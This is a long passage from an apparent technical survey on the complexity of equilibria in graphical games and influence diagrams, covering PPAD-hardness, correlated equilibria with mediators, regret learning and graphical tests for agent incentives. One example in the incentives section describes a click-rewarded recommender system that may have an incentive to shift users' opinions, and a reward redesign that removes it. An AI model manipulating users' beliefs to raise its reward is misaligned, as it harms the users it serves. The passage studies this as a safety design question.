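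Finding an approximate equilibrium belongs to PPAD because of a function that Nash used in his 1951 proof. (The earlier proof with Kakutani's theorem used sets of best responses instead.) If an agent's current policy gives action j probability xⱼ, the function replaces it with

yⱼ = (xⱼ + gⱼ) / (1 + Σₖ gₖ)

where gⱼ is how much more the agent would expect from always taking action j than from its current policy, or 0 if it would not expect more. The function moves probability towards better actions, and its fixed points are the equilibria. An algorithm by Gerard van der Laan and Dolf Talman divides the space of policies into tiny cells and follows a path from one cell to the next. The path can end only in a cell whose points are all approximate equilibria.

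### Small games that do arithmetic

The harder step was to show that equilibria can encode every problem in PPAD. Daskalakis and colleagues did this with small graphical games, called gadgets, that perform arithmetic. An agent with two actions, 0 and 1, represents a number by its probability of choosing 1.

The copying gadget has an input agent that chooses 1 with probability x, an output agent that chooses 1 with probability z, and a helper. The output agent gets a payoff of 1 if its action differs from the helper's. If the helper chooses 1, it gets a payoff of 1 when the output agent also chooses 1, so its expected payoff is z. If the helper chooses 0, it gets a payoff of 1 when the input agent chooses 1, so its expected payoff is x.

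- If z > x, the helper chooses 1. The output agent then prefers 0, so z = 0, which is a contradiction.
- If z < x, the helper chooses 0. The output agent then prefers 1, so z = 1, which is also a contradiction.

So z = x in every equilibrium. Changing what the helper expects from choosing 0 gives other operations.

| Helper's expected payoff from choosing 0 | Number that the output agent represents |
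|---|---|
| x + y | Their sum, or 1 if the sum is larger |
| x − y | Their difference, or 0 if it is negative |
| xy | Their product |

A gadget's output can feed back into an earlier input. Suppose one gadget copies x, a second multiplies x by the copy to get x², and a third requires the agent that represents x to represent 1 − x². An equilibrium must satisfy x = 1 − x², so x = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. This game has only six agents, payoffs of 0 and 1, and at most three neighbours per agent, but its only equilibrium involves an irrational number.

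The full proof uses the same kind of loop for a much more complicated function. Three agents represent the coordinates of a point in a cube. Gadgets extract the binary digits of the coordinates and simulate a circuit that computes a small displacement. Other gadgets add the displacement to the point and send the result back to the first three agents. The profile can be an equilibrium only if the displacement is zero, which makes the point a fixed point.

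To connect this with End of the Line, Daskalakis and colleagues draw that problem's paths as thin tubes inside the cube. They divide the cube into small cells and assign each cell one of four displacements:

(α, 0, 0), (0, α, 0), (0, 0, α) and (−α, −α, −α).

These four add up to zero, so they can cancel only where all four meet. The cells around a tube are arranged so that all four meet only at the ends of the paths, excluding the known start. An equilibrium of the game therefore gives a solution to End of the Line.

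A gadget that compares two numbers can give any output when they are equal, so the extracted digits may be wrong near a boundary. The construction handles this by averaging the displacement over many nearby points.

### What this means for MAIDs

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium in a graphical game is PPAD-complete even when agents have two actions and at most three neighbours. It is therefore just as hard in MAIDs with yes-or-no decisions, no observations, no chance variables and payoff tables of at most 16 entries.

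The yes-or-no questions about best responses, verification and existence are all easy in these diagrams. To find a best response, an agent compares two actions across at most eight combinations of its neighbours' choices. To verify a profile, we repeat this comparison for every agent. An equilibrium always exists. The difficulty of finding one comes entirely from the mutual dependence between decisions, and it remains even when each agent has few neighbours.

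Blum and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether an equilibrium is the only one in graphical games where each payoff depends on at most five agents, and the result carries over to MAIDs.

Daskalakis and colleagues argue that such results weaken the case for using equilibrium to predict behaviour: "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market." But the hard games in the proof are elaborate constructions designed to simulate circuits, and simpler games, such as the chains that the continuation method solved, may be much easier to solve.

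### Rough approximations

The first hardness proofs concerned extremely accurate equilibria, with errors that shrink exponentially as the game grows. Later work asked whether a rough answer would be easier to find. There are two common standards, both with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

- In an ε-equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by switching policies.
- In a well-supported ε-equilibrium, agents never use an action that is more than ε worse than their best one, even with a small probability.

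If each agent has two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, tossing fair coins gives an ε-equilibrium with ε = 1/2, because each agent takes its best action at least half the time and loses at most 1 otherwise. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022) proved in *Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* that finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete for any smaller constant ε. If payoffs ranged from £0 to £100, even finding strategies where no agent could gain more than £49 by switching would be as hard as End of the Line.

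The well-supported standard is harder to meet. If at most d other agents affect each payoff, with d at least 2, the problem changes from PPAD-complete to polynomial at exactly

ε = 1 − 2/(2ᵈ + 1).

This threshold is 0.6 for two neighbours, about 0.78 for three and 0.94 for five. At the threshold, a simple algorithm works. It finds agents with an action that is within ε of the best whatever their neighbours do, fixes those actions, and repeats until there are no more such agents. The remaining agents then choose between their two actions with equal probability.

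The hardness proofs start from the Pure-Circuit problem, which Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues introduced and proved PPAD-complete in *Pure-Circuit* (2022). Each node of a circuit has the value 0, 1 or "undetermined", and the circuit may contain loops. Ordinary logic gates restrict their output only when their inputs determine it. A gate called PURIFY has two outputs. At least one must be 0 or 1, and both must copy the input if it is 0 or 1. Without this gate, marking every node "undetermined" would solve the problem.

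In the game, agents represent 0 and 1 by always choosing one action, and "undetermined" by randomising. A NOT gate is an agent that gets a payoff of 1 for choosing the opposite of its input and 0 for matching it. When the input is certain, the wrong action is worse by 1, so the gate works even if ε is close to 1.

Older proofs used circuits of approximate arithmetic gates like the gadgets above. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, proved that solving these circuits is PPAD-complete for every constant error below 1/6 and takes polynomial time for errors of 1/6 or more. The best previous bounds were 1/10 and 1/2, respectively. Hardness proofs that need a larger error must therefore start from another problem, such as Pure-Circuit, or use special features of the game.

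### Exact equilibria and refinements

An approximate equilibrium may be far from an exact one. If an agent has two actions and one is worth only 0.01 more than the other, always choosing the worse action is a 0.01-equilibrium for that agent, but the exact equilibrium never uses that action.

A game with two agents and rational payoffs always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities, which a program can write down exactly, but with three or more agents all the equilibria may be irrational. In 2010 Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis defined FIXP, the class of problems that reduce to finding exact fixed points of functions built from arithmetic, maximums and minimums. They proved that finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete for three or more agents. Even finding a point close to an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, a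 problem that nobody has shown to be in NP.

Equilibrium refinements add a different difficulty. In 2010 Kristoffer Hansen, Peter Bro Miltersen and Troels Sørensen proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given pure equilibrium of a three-agent game is trembling-hand perfect. Checking that it is a Nash equilibrium takes only a few comparisons in the payoff tables, but checking that it is trembling-hand perfect requires considering every pattern of small mistakes. In 2014, together with Etessami, they showed that approximating some trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is no harder than approximating a Nash equilibrium, up to a polynomial factor. It can therefore be easier to approximate a refined equilibrium than to test a proposed one.

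### Pure equilibria

A graphical game may have no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which no agent randomises. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, and *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) shows that the problem remains NP-complete for some games in which agents have many actions relative to their number of neighbours.

The question is much easier for graphs with small treewidth if each agent has few neighbours. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited* (Lampis and Lu, 2026) gives a faster algorithm than the standard method. With two actions and three neighbours per agent and treewidth 10, it reduces the exponential factor in the running time from 2⁴⁰ to 2³⁰. If the pathwidth is also 10, another algorithm in the paper reduces the factor to 2²⁰, about a million.

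*A Study on the Stability and Efficiency of Graphical Games* (Ismaili, Bampis and colleagues, 2013) examined typical games, with payoffs drawn at random, instead of the worst case. Pure equilibria almost never existed on paths and binary trees with about 100 agents. Yet there were profiles in which, on average, only 3% to 6% of agents were not playing a best response. On a path of 200 agents, a designer might need to fix the actions of only about ten to make the rest stable.

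### Which graphs remain tractable

The table lists the main results for equilibria in which agents may randomise. In a polymatrix game, each agent plays a separate two-agent game with each neighbour, uses the same action in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs.

| Graph | Accuracy | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Influence never leads back to its start | Exact | Polynomial |
| Paths and cycles, two actions | Exact | Polynomial |
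| Trees, limited actions and neighbours | Within ε | Polynomial in the game's size and 1/ε |
| Trees, polymatrix, 20 actions | Exact | PPAD-complete |
| At most three neighbours, constant pathwidth | Very high | PPAD-complete |
| Any shape, two actions | Any constant ε below 1/2 | PPAD-complete |

Accuracy matters so much because a very small permitted error ε can be written in few digits. An error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ takes only about a hundred binary digits, but an algorithm whose running time is proportional to 1/ε would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps. A problem can therefore be easy when ε is 1% and PPAD-complete when ε may be exponentially small.

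Other compact formats have the same difficulty. In an action-graph game, the nodes are actions rather than agents, and a payoff depends on how many agents choose neighbouring actions. This format suits games such as choosing where to open a shop. Action-graph games can represent any graphical game without taking much more space, so finding an equilibrium in them is also PPAD-hard.

### Unproved assumptions

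PPAD-completeness is proved by translating problems into each other. It rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if PPAD differs from P, which nobody has proved. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, PPAD would also equal P, because a program can quickly check a proposed end of a line. One piece of evidence for the assumption is that any algorithm that can only evaluate a function, without examining the circuit that computes it, needs exponential time to find some fixed points. Elkind and colleagues' lower bound for two-pass tree algorithms needs no unproved assumption.

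Some results give a specific running time, which requires a stronger assumption than PPAD ≠ P. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, assumed that End of the Line takes roughly exponential time, a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD. Under this assumption, for some constant ε, finding an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-agent game with n actions takes about n^(log n) time, which matches the best known algorithm.

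The original Exponential Time Hypothesis is the same claim about testing whether logical formulas can be true. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had disproved it, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. According to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science* (Popular AI, 2026), the company also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The result does not make P equal to NP or to PPAD. But a faster method for formulas also speeds up End of the Line, since a formula can describe what counts as a solution. The PPAD version may still hold, depending on the size of the speed-up, but Rubinstein's bound is now less secure than the PPAD-completeness results.

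Another conjecture, called PCP for PPAD, states that finding an approximate solution to a circuit remains PPAD-hard for some constant error, even if some small constant fraction of the gates may fail completely. According to *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), OpenAI has announced a proof of the stronger form, which keeps the translated problems almost as small as the originals. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) shows that this conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD together imply that some polymatrix games with two actions and at most three neighbours per agent take nearly exponential time to solve, even if a small fraction of agents may play arbitrarily badly. If the announced proof is correct, this conclusion depends only on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD.

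The permitted fraction of failures cannot be large, because Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give a polynomial-time algorithm for arithmetic circuits in which more than a fifth of the gates may fail. The algorithm works for any constant error bound on the other gates.

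## Does a mediator make equilibria easier to find?

In a Nash equilibrium, the agents randomise independently. In 1974 Robert Aumann proposed the correlated equilibrium, which drops this requirement. A mediator draws a pure policy profile at random from a distribution κ that everyone knows, then privately tells each agent its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by disobeying while the others obey. That is, for every agent i, every policy σᵢ that the mediator might recommend and every alternative τᵢ,

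Σ κ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) · [EUᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) − EUᵢ(τᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

where the sum runs over the other agents' pure policies σ₋ᵢ.

### From a fixed point to linear constraints

The expected utilities in this formula are fixed numbers, so the only unknowns are the probabilities in κ, and every constraint is linear in them. For example, suppose the two taxis have to choose hotels at the same time, and each gets 4.5 instead of 1 if both park at the cheap hotel. The letters are the mediator's probabilities.

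| | Second taxi at expensive hotel | Second taxi at cheap hotel |
|---|---|---|
| First taxi at expensive hotel | 2, 2 (a) | 5, 3 (b) |
| First taxi at cheap hotel | 3, 5 (c) | 4.5, 4.5 (d) |

If the mediator sends the first taxi to the expensive hotel, obeying is at least as good as switching when 2a + 5b ≥ 3a + 4.5b, which simplifies to b ≥ 2a. The same comparison for the other three pieces of advice gives c ≥ 2a, 2c ≥ d and 2b ≥ d. Any probabilities that satisfy these four inequalities are a correlated equilibrium.

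A Nash equilibrium must also satisfy ad = bc, because the taxis choose independently. This equation multiplies unknowns together, and only three points satisfy both it and the inequalities. A correlated equilibrium need not satisfy it, so the correlated equilibria form a convex set with flat sides. A linear program can therefore find a correlated equilibrium, or one with the highest total payoff, in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table.

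Every Nash equilibrium in mixed policies is also a correlated equilibrium, in which the mediator draws each agent's policy independently. Every MAID therefore has a correlated equilibrium, even if its agents are forgetful.

### Public and private advice

Fox and colleagues represent the mediator as an extra variable C, which has no parents and whose values are pure policy profiles. C is a chance variable because its distribution is fixed before play, whereas an agent using a mixed policy chooses the distribution of its own initial draw. The agents' choices are still decision variables because the agents can disobey the mediator.

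If the advice is public, C has an arrow to every decision. If it is private, C has an arrow to a separate variable for each agent. Each variable contains only that agent's policy and has arrows to that agent's decisions.

With public advice, every profile the mediator recommends must be a Nash equilibrium, so the agents' expected payoffs are averages of Nash payoffs. In the taxi game, the payoffs add up to 8 in all three Nash equilibria, so public advice cannot raise the total above 8.

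A mediator that advises each taxi privately can sustain an equilibrium that would fail if the advice were public. Suppose the mediator sends both taxis to the cheap hotel with probability 1/2, and otherwise sends them to different hotels, with probability 1/4 for each arrangement. A taxi advised to go to the cheap hotel infers that the other is there with probability 2/3. It expects 4 whether it obeys or switches, so it has no reason to disobey. A taxi advised to go to the expensive hotel knows that the other is at the cheap one, and gets 5 by obeying. Each taxi expects 4.25 overall, for a total of 8.5. If the advice were public, either taxi would switch to the expensive hotel whenever the mediator sent both to the cheap one.

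### A hiring game with free signals

Private advice does not help in every game. Fox and colleagues change the job-market game so that the applicant, Alice, sends one of two signals, neither of which directly reduces her payoff. As before, she is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and the employer, Bob, sees only the signal. Each cell gives Alice's payoff and then Bob's.

| Alice's temperament | Bob hires | Bob rejects |
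|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | 4, 10 | 0, 6 |
| Lazy | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |

Bob should hire only if Alice is hard-working with probability at least 3/5. Without further information, hiring is worth 5 to him and rejecting is worth 6.

Fox and colleagues write out the 24 inequalities for this game and find that every correlated equilibrium gives Alice 0 and Bob 6. There is also a shorter argument. Alice's advice is a complete policy, with a signal for each temperament. Whichever temperament she has, she wants the job and can send either signal, so she obeys only if both temperaments have the same chance of being hired. Let h be that chance, averaged over the mediator's advice. Bob then expects

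6 + ½ · h · 4 − ½ · h · 6 = 6 − h.

He can get 6 by always rejecting, so h must be 0.

Alice's signal can depend on her temperament in some of these equilibria, so Fox and colleagues are not quite right that she always sends the same one. The mediator can toss a coin to decide which signal means "hard-working" and tell only Alice the result. Bob then learns nothing from the signal and still rejects her.

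### Advice one decision at a time

The mediator can do better by telling Alice less. In a MAID correlated equilibrium, as Fox and colleagues define it, the mediator still draws a whole profile at the start, but advises an agent on a decision only when the agent reaches it, and only for the context that has arisen. If an agent disobeys, the mediator stops advising it but continues to advise the others. In the diagram, each decision has its own advice variable, with arrows into it from C and from whatever the agent observes at that decision.

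*Extensive-form correlated equilibrium* (von Stengel and Forges, 2008) introduced equilibrium with staged advice for game trees with perfect recall. Every ordinary correlated equilibrium is also an equilibrium with staged advice, because an agent that knows less about its future advice has fewer ways to exploit it.

In the hiring game, the mediator picks one of the two signals at random as a password. It gives Alice the password if she is hard-working and a randomly chosen signal if she is lazy. It advises Bob to hire her if her signal matches the password and to reject her otherwise.

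A hard-working Alice always matches, and a lazy one matches half the time. When the signal matches, the probability that she is hard-working is

(1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

Hiring is then worth 10 × 2/3 ≈ 6.67 to Bob, which is more than 6. If the signal does not match, Alice must be lazy, so Bob should reject her. Alice has no reason to disobey either. If she is hard-working, the password guarantees her the job, and if she is lazy, both signals give her the same chance of being hired.

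- Alice expects ½ × 4 + ¼ × 6 = 3.5.
- Bob expects ¾ × 6.67 + ¼ × 6 = 6.5.

Alice and Bob both do better than in any ordinary correlated equilibrium, where Alice would receive her whole policy in advance. She would then know the password even when lazy and would always use it, so Bob would learn nothing from a match and would stop hiring.

With more signals, a lazy applicant would be less likely to guess the password. With ten, Bob would expect 7.7 and Alice 2.3.

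### Computing an equilibrium with staged advice

Staged advice also makes computation easier. For an ordinary correlated equilibrium, the constraints compare whole pure policies. With staged advice, an agent considers disobeying in one context and then acting as well as it can without further advice, so the constraints can be organized by context instead. An owner in the road game has trillions of pure policies but only 27 contexts.

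In 2008 Wan Huang and Bernhard von Stengel used this to find an extensive-form correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. Fox and colleagues adapt the method to diagrams and state that the adapted version takes polynomial time if treewidth is bounded and every agent has sufficient recall. Bounded treewidth makes it unnecessary to build the game tree.

They only sketch the proof, matching decision contexts with information sets and noting that sufficient recall allows a suitable ordering of the contexts. However, Huang and von Stengel assumed perfect recall, and the sketch does not show how to handle an agent that has forgotten something relevant to its advice. The result is therefore better supported for agents with perfect recall.

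### How hard is the ordinary kind?

In 2023 Fox and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether a program could find an ordinary correlated equilibrium of a game tree or a MAID in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method by Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden had existed since 2008, but it requires that each agent have few pure policies and that expected utilities be easy to calculate when agents randomise independently (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026, *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*).

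Graphical games with few neighbours per agent meet both conditions. With 30 agents and two actions each, the linear program has 60 obedience constraints but over a billion unknown probabilities, one for each action profile. The method finds a solution without listing all these probabilities. So a mediator makes equilibria easier to find in these games, where finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

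In a game tree, the number of pure policies can be exponential in the size of the tree. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) and another group's work that year gave the first efficient ways to approximate correlated equilibria in this case. For a tree of size N and a permitted error of ε, *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) gives the running time as N raised to a power roughly proportional to 1/ε. This is polynomial for any fixed ε, but halving the error roughly squares the time.

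The exact problem is in PPAD for game trees with perfect recall and any number of agents, as Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Find a Nash equilibrium with an extremely small error, which is a problem in PPAD.
2. Replace it with a distribution over a short list of pure policy profiles that gives every agent the same incentives to disobey. For a tree with N leaves, the list has at most 1 + N(N − 1) profiles, or 9,901 when N is 100.
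3. Use a linear program to adjust the probabilities on this list until no agent can gain at all.

The result is exact and uses only fractions, even with three or more agents, when every Nash equilibrium may involve irrational probabilities.

Cheval and colleagues prove that the problem is PPAD-complete for two agents if the mediator may use only a limited number of profiles. They add a guessing game with m labels to the original game, in which one agent wants to match the other's label and the other wants to avoid a match. Keeping both labels unpredictable takes at least m² profiles. If the limit is only slightly higher, the mediator can barely correlate the agents' choices in the original game, so those choices form an approximate Nash equilibrium. It remains open whether the problem is still PPAD-hard without such a limit.

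Anagnostides and colleagues prove a related result for a broader class of games, in which each agent chooses a point from a region with flat sides. In these games, finding even an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard if the error must be very small and the list of profiles can have only polynomial length. The basic idea uses two agents and a function f. The first agent chooses a point x and tries to match the second agent's point y, while the second tries to match f(x). A Nash equilibrium requires x = f(x). In a correlated equilibrium, each x need only be an average of values of f at points that the mediator might recommend. But the proof combines many versions of f in one game, and any short list of points that works for all of them yields an approximate fixed point. The hardness proof does not cover game trees, which are a special case of this class.

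*Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) gives an approximation algorithm for an important kind of sequential game, in which a fixed number of agents move between shared states for a limited number of steps. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε.

Finding the best equilibrium is harder than finding just one. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* reports that, for game trees with chance moves and many agents, deciding whether an equilibrium can reach a target total payoff is NP-complete with staged advice and ∃R-complete for Nash equilibria. For ordinary correlated equilibria, Cheval and colleagues report a 2026 proof by Florian Horn that this problem is EXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time program can solve it. One difficulty is that the best distribution may need exponentially many profiles.

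All these results measure running time by the size of the game tree. A MAID can be exponentially smaller than its game tree, so the results do not settle how hard it is to find an ordinary correlated equilibrium in a MAID with small treewidth.

### Learning without a mediator

There may be no mediator whom all the agents trust, and staged advice requires more than trust. In the hiring game, the mediator must know Alice's temperament without asking her, because a lazy Alice would claim to be hard-working and learn the password.

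The usual reply is that agents can reach correlated play by learning from repeated games. Suppose an agent uses policy xₜ in round t, and let uₜ(x) be what policy x would have earned against the others in that round. The agent's swap regret after T rounds is the highest value, over all rules φ that replace each policy with another, of

(1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(φ(xₜ)) − uₜ(xₜ)].

If no agent's swap regret is above ε, the record of play is an approximate correlated equilibrium. If a mediator picked a past round at random and recommended the policies from it, no agent could gain more than ε on average by disobeying. The shared history correlates the agents' policies, as a mediator would, although play in any single round may be far from an equilibrium.

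Weaker kinds of regret allow fewer replacements and lead to weaker equilibria. The table shows how many rounds learners need in game trees with perfect recall.

| Replacements that the agent considers | Kind of correlated equilibrium | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed policy in every round | Coarse | Polynomial |
| A new course of action after a particular piece of advice | Extensive-form | Polynomial |
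| Any linear change to its policy | Linear | Polynomial |
| Any policy for any other | Ordinary | Polynomial only if the error is fixed |

*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) credits the extensive-form result to work from 2022 in which each agent learns separately. That result is proved for game trees in which the mediator gives advice in stages. Fox and colleagues do not give a learning process for their version. The game-tree result should apply to the tree of any MAID with perfect recall, but the number of learning rounds would then depend on the size of the tree.

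A mediator makes ordinary correlated equilibria easier to find when each agent has few pure policies. In game trees, it helps only with rough approximations. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner may need exponentially many rounds to guarantee a small swap regret, however much computing power it has. An earlier version of the proof appeared in *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games* (2024). The proof uses payoffs that an adversary fixes in advance, so it limits what a learner can guarantee by itself but does not rule out faster ways to compute an equilibrium.

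Coarse correlated equilibria are the easiest to learn, but they assume that agents decide whether to obey before they hear their advice. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* gives an example with two players. Either can end the game by choosing "stop", which gives both of them 2. Otherwise each chooses "large" or "small". If they choose the same, both get nothing. If they differ, the player who chose "large" gets 5 and the other gets 1. Suppose a mediator randomly picks one player to advise "large" and advises the other "small". Each gets 3 on average if both obey. A player who instead commits to one choice before hearing the advice gets at most 2.5, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not an ordinary correlated equilibrium, because a player who hears "small" would rather stop and get 2.

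When agents learn an equilibrium, a mediator also can't choose which one they reach. In the free-signal hiring game, "always reject" is part of an equilibrium of every kind in the table. Agents who learn by reducing their regret could settle there, with payoffs of 0 for Alice and 6 for Bob, even though staged advice could give them 3.5 and 6.5.

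## Can an agent's incentives be read off the diagram?

An agent's incentives can only partly be read off the diagram. If no path of arrows would let an agent gain by influencing a variable, the agent has no incentive to influence it, whatever the probabilities and payoffs are. If there is such a path, the agent may or may not have the incentive, and in a game this can depend on which equilibrium the agents play.

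### One agent with one decision

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) studies diagrams with a single decision D. Its arrows are causal, so an arrow from X to Y means that changing X can change Y. The paper gives exact graphical tests for four properties of a variable X. In the table, an observation is ignorable if it passes the d-separation test described earlier, so the agent can always do equally well without it.

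| Property of X | Meaning | The graph permits it exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent would do better if it saw X before deciding | X would not be ignorable if we added an arrow from X to D |
| Response incentive | Under every optimal policy, some change in X would change the decision | A directed path leads from X to D after we remove ignorable observations |
| Value of control | The agent would do better if it could set X itself | A directed path leads from X to a utility after we remove ignorable observations |
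| Instrumental control incentive | The decision affects the agent's payoff through X | A directed path leads from D through X to a utility |

The last property has the most complicated definition. In some decision context pa_D, there must be an alternative decision d for which, under every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d) | pa_D] ≠ E[U | pa_D].

Here U(X_d) is the payoff the agent would get if X took the value it would have had under d, while everything else still followed from the actual decision. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early version of this property because value of control also applies to things an agent cannot bring about. A chess program would benefit from controlling whether its opponent resigns at once, even if none of its moves could cause the resignation.

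Everitt and colleagues apply the tests to a system that chooses which posts to show a user and earns a reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change the user's opinions. Suppose the designers instead reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. No path then leads from the posts through the changed opinions to the reward, so the system cannot have this incentive.

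In another example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race influences which school an applicant attended, and the school influences the grades. Gender has no effect on grades. The predictor may have a response incentive on race, which it never observes, but not on gender. Removing the school from its inputs would remove the incentive.

The tests are complete in the same sense as s-reachability, meaning that if the graph permits an incentive, some choice of probabilities and payoffs produces it. For value of information, d-separation alone does not prove this, because an observation can change the probabilities of different payoffs without changing the best payoff the agent can achieve. Everitt and colleagues point out this gap in a 1999 proof and fill it by constructing, for every graph that permits the incentive, an example in which it occurs.

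Even when the diagram rules out an instrumental control incentive on X, the agent may still change X as a side effect. When it rules out a response incentive on X, some optimal policy ignores X, but the agent might use a different optimal policy that responds to X.

### Different incentives in the same game

Once we fix the other agents' rules, their decisions behave like chance variables, so we can apply these tests to an agent with one decision in a larger game. But the agent's optimal policies depend on the rules we fixed.

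In the job-market game, the worker may have an incentive to influence hiring because there is a path education → job → worker's payoff. We measure this incentive by how much the worker would gain if the firm treated them as a graduate instead of a non-graduate, with the cost of education held fixed. A job is worth 5, so the gain is 5 times the difference between a graduate's and a non-graduate's chance of being hired.

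| Equilibrium | Chance of a job with a degree | Chance without a degree | Value of the degree's effect on hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody studies and the firm hires everyone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half of the hard workers study | 1 | 4/5 | 1 |
| Everybody studies and the firm hires only graduates | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The graph, the probabilities and the payoffs are the same in all three rows. Everitt and colleagues note that a graph does not show how strong an incentive is. In this game, we also need to choose an equilibrium before we can work out the strength from the probabilities and payoffs.

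According to the graph, education can have value of information for the firm, because a degree may be evidence about temperament. But in all three equilibria in the table, the firm earns 1/2, the same as it gets by hiring everybody, so seeing the degree is worth nothing to it. The firm would earn 3/2 on average if only hard workers studied and it hired only graduates, but that is not an equilibrium.

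The last row also shows that an agent can respond to a variable without having an incentive to do so. The firm's rule is to hire based on education, but the firm would do equally well by hiring everyone. An observer who saw the rule might wrongly conclude that the firm valued education.

### What the graph can rule out

We can sometimes tell from the diagram that an agent lacks an incentive in every equilibrium. If no directed path leads from an agent's decision through X to its payoff, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on X, whatever decision rules the other agents use. We can check this without knowing the payoffs or finding an equilibrium.

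This conclusion assumes that the other agents keep their rules when the agent changes its own. In the game where one taxi parks after seeing where the other has parked, no path leads from the second taxi's decision to the first taxi's, because the first has already parked. But if the second taxi could publicly commit in advance to parking at the expensive hotel, the first would choose the cheap one, and the second would get 5 instead of 3.

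The second taxi's influence runs through the rules:

second taxi's rule → first taxi's rule → first taxi's decision → second taxi's payoff

This path appears in the mechanised graph but not in the ordinary diagram. So if an agent can make commitments or build a reputation, we have to check the mechanised graph before ruling out an incentive.

To establish that an incentive exists, we need the probabilities and payoffs as well as the diagram. If the incentive's existence or strength varies between equilibria, we also need a reason to expect one equilibrium over another, or we have to report all the possibilities.

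### Answering a question for every equilibrium

Hammond and colleagues report all the possibilities. Their causal games are multi-agent influence diagrams with causal arrows and an assumption about how agents choose their decision rules. The policy profiles that satisfy this assumption are called the game's rational outcomes. If each agent has one decision and chooses a best response, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria.

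The answer to a question is then a set of values, one for each rational outcome. We can ask whether a claim is true in every outcome or in at least one, or what the highest and lowest values are. We could also assign a probability to each equilibrium, but those probabilities are not part of the game.

The set of equilibria can be empty. Forgetful pennies, for example, has no equilibrium in behavioural policies, so any claim about what Bob does "in every equilibrium" is vacuously true. We should therefore check that an equilibrium exists before relying on such a claim.

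### Interventions that agents know about

The effect of changing a game depends on whether the agents know about the change when they choose their rules. Hammond and colleagues call a change the agents know about at that point a pre-policy intervention, and one they do not know about a post-policy intervention. The terms do not refer to when the change takes effect during play.

Suppose we force the worker to go to university and ask for the worker's expected payoff.

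**The firm does not know.** The firm keeps the rule it already had. Let h be the probability that this rule gives a graduate the job. University costs the worker 3/2 on average, so the expected payoff is

5h − 3/2.

In the equilibria where some workers study, the firm hires every graduate, so h = 1 and the answer is 3.5. In the equilibria where nobody studies, the firm never meets a graduate, so h can take any value from 0 to 1, and the answer rises with it from −1.5 to 3.5. Hammond and colleagues list only the two end points, but every value between them also belongs to an equilibrium. Trembling-hand perfection does not narrow the range, because different patterns of small mistakes can justify any value of h.

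**The firm knows.** Everyone now has a degree, so half of all graduates are hard-working. This is above the threshold of 1/3, so the firm hires them. The worker's expected payoff is 3.5.

The range shrinks to one number because only the firm still has a choice, and it has a unique best response to graduates. In a larger game, an announced intervention could leave several agents whose decisions depend on each other, so the answer might still be a range.

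Observing that a worker went to university rules out the equilibria where nobody studies. The expected payoff is then 3.5 if everybody studies or 4 if only hard workers do. Forcing a worker to study gives no evidence about their temperament or the equilibrium.

The same distinction affects the value of information. An agent playing alone never loses by seeing more, because it can ignore what it sees. In a game, seeing more can hurt an agent, because others may behave differently if they know what it can see. When the second taxi sees the first taxi's choice, it gets 3 in the subgame-perfect equilibrium. If it could not see that choice, and the first taxi knew this, the game would have three equilibria, giving the second taxi 3, 5 or 2.6. Being able to see the choice is therefore worth 0, −2 or 0.4 to the second taxi, depending on which equilibrium would otherwise occur.

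Counterfactual questions require a further assumption. Suppose a firm that randomises its hiring decisions has rejected an applicant without a degree, and we ask whether it would have hired the same person with one. The firm's rule gives the probability of each decision, but not how the random draws for graduates and non-graduates are related. Hammond and colleagues assume that the draws are independent across contexts and across rules. Another assumption could give a different answer even in the same equilibrium.

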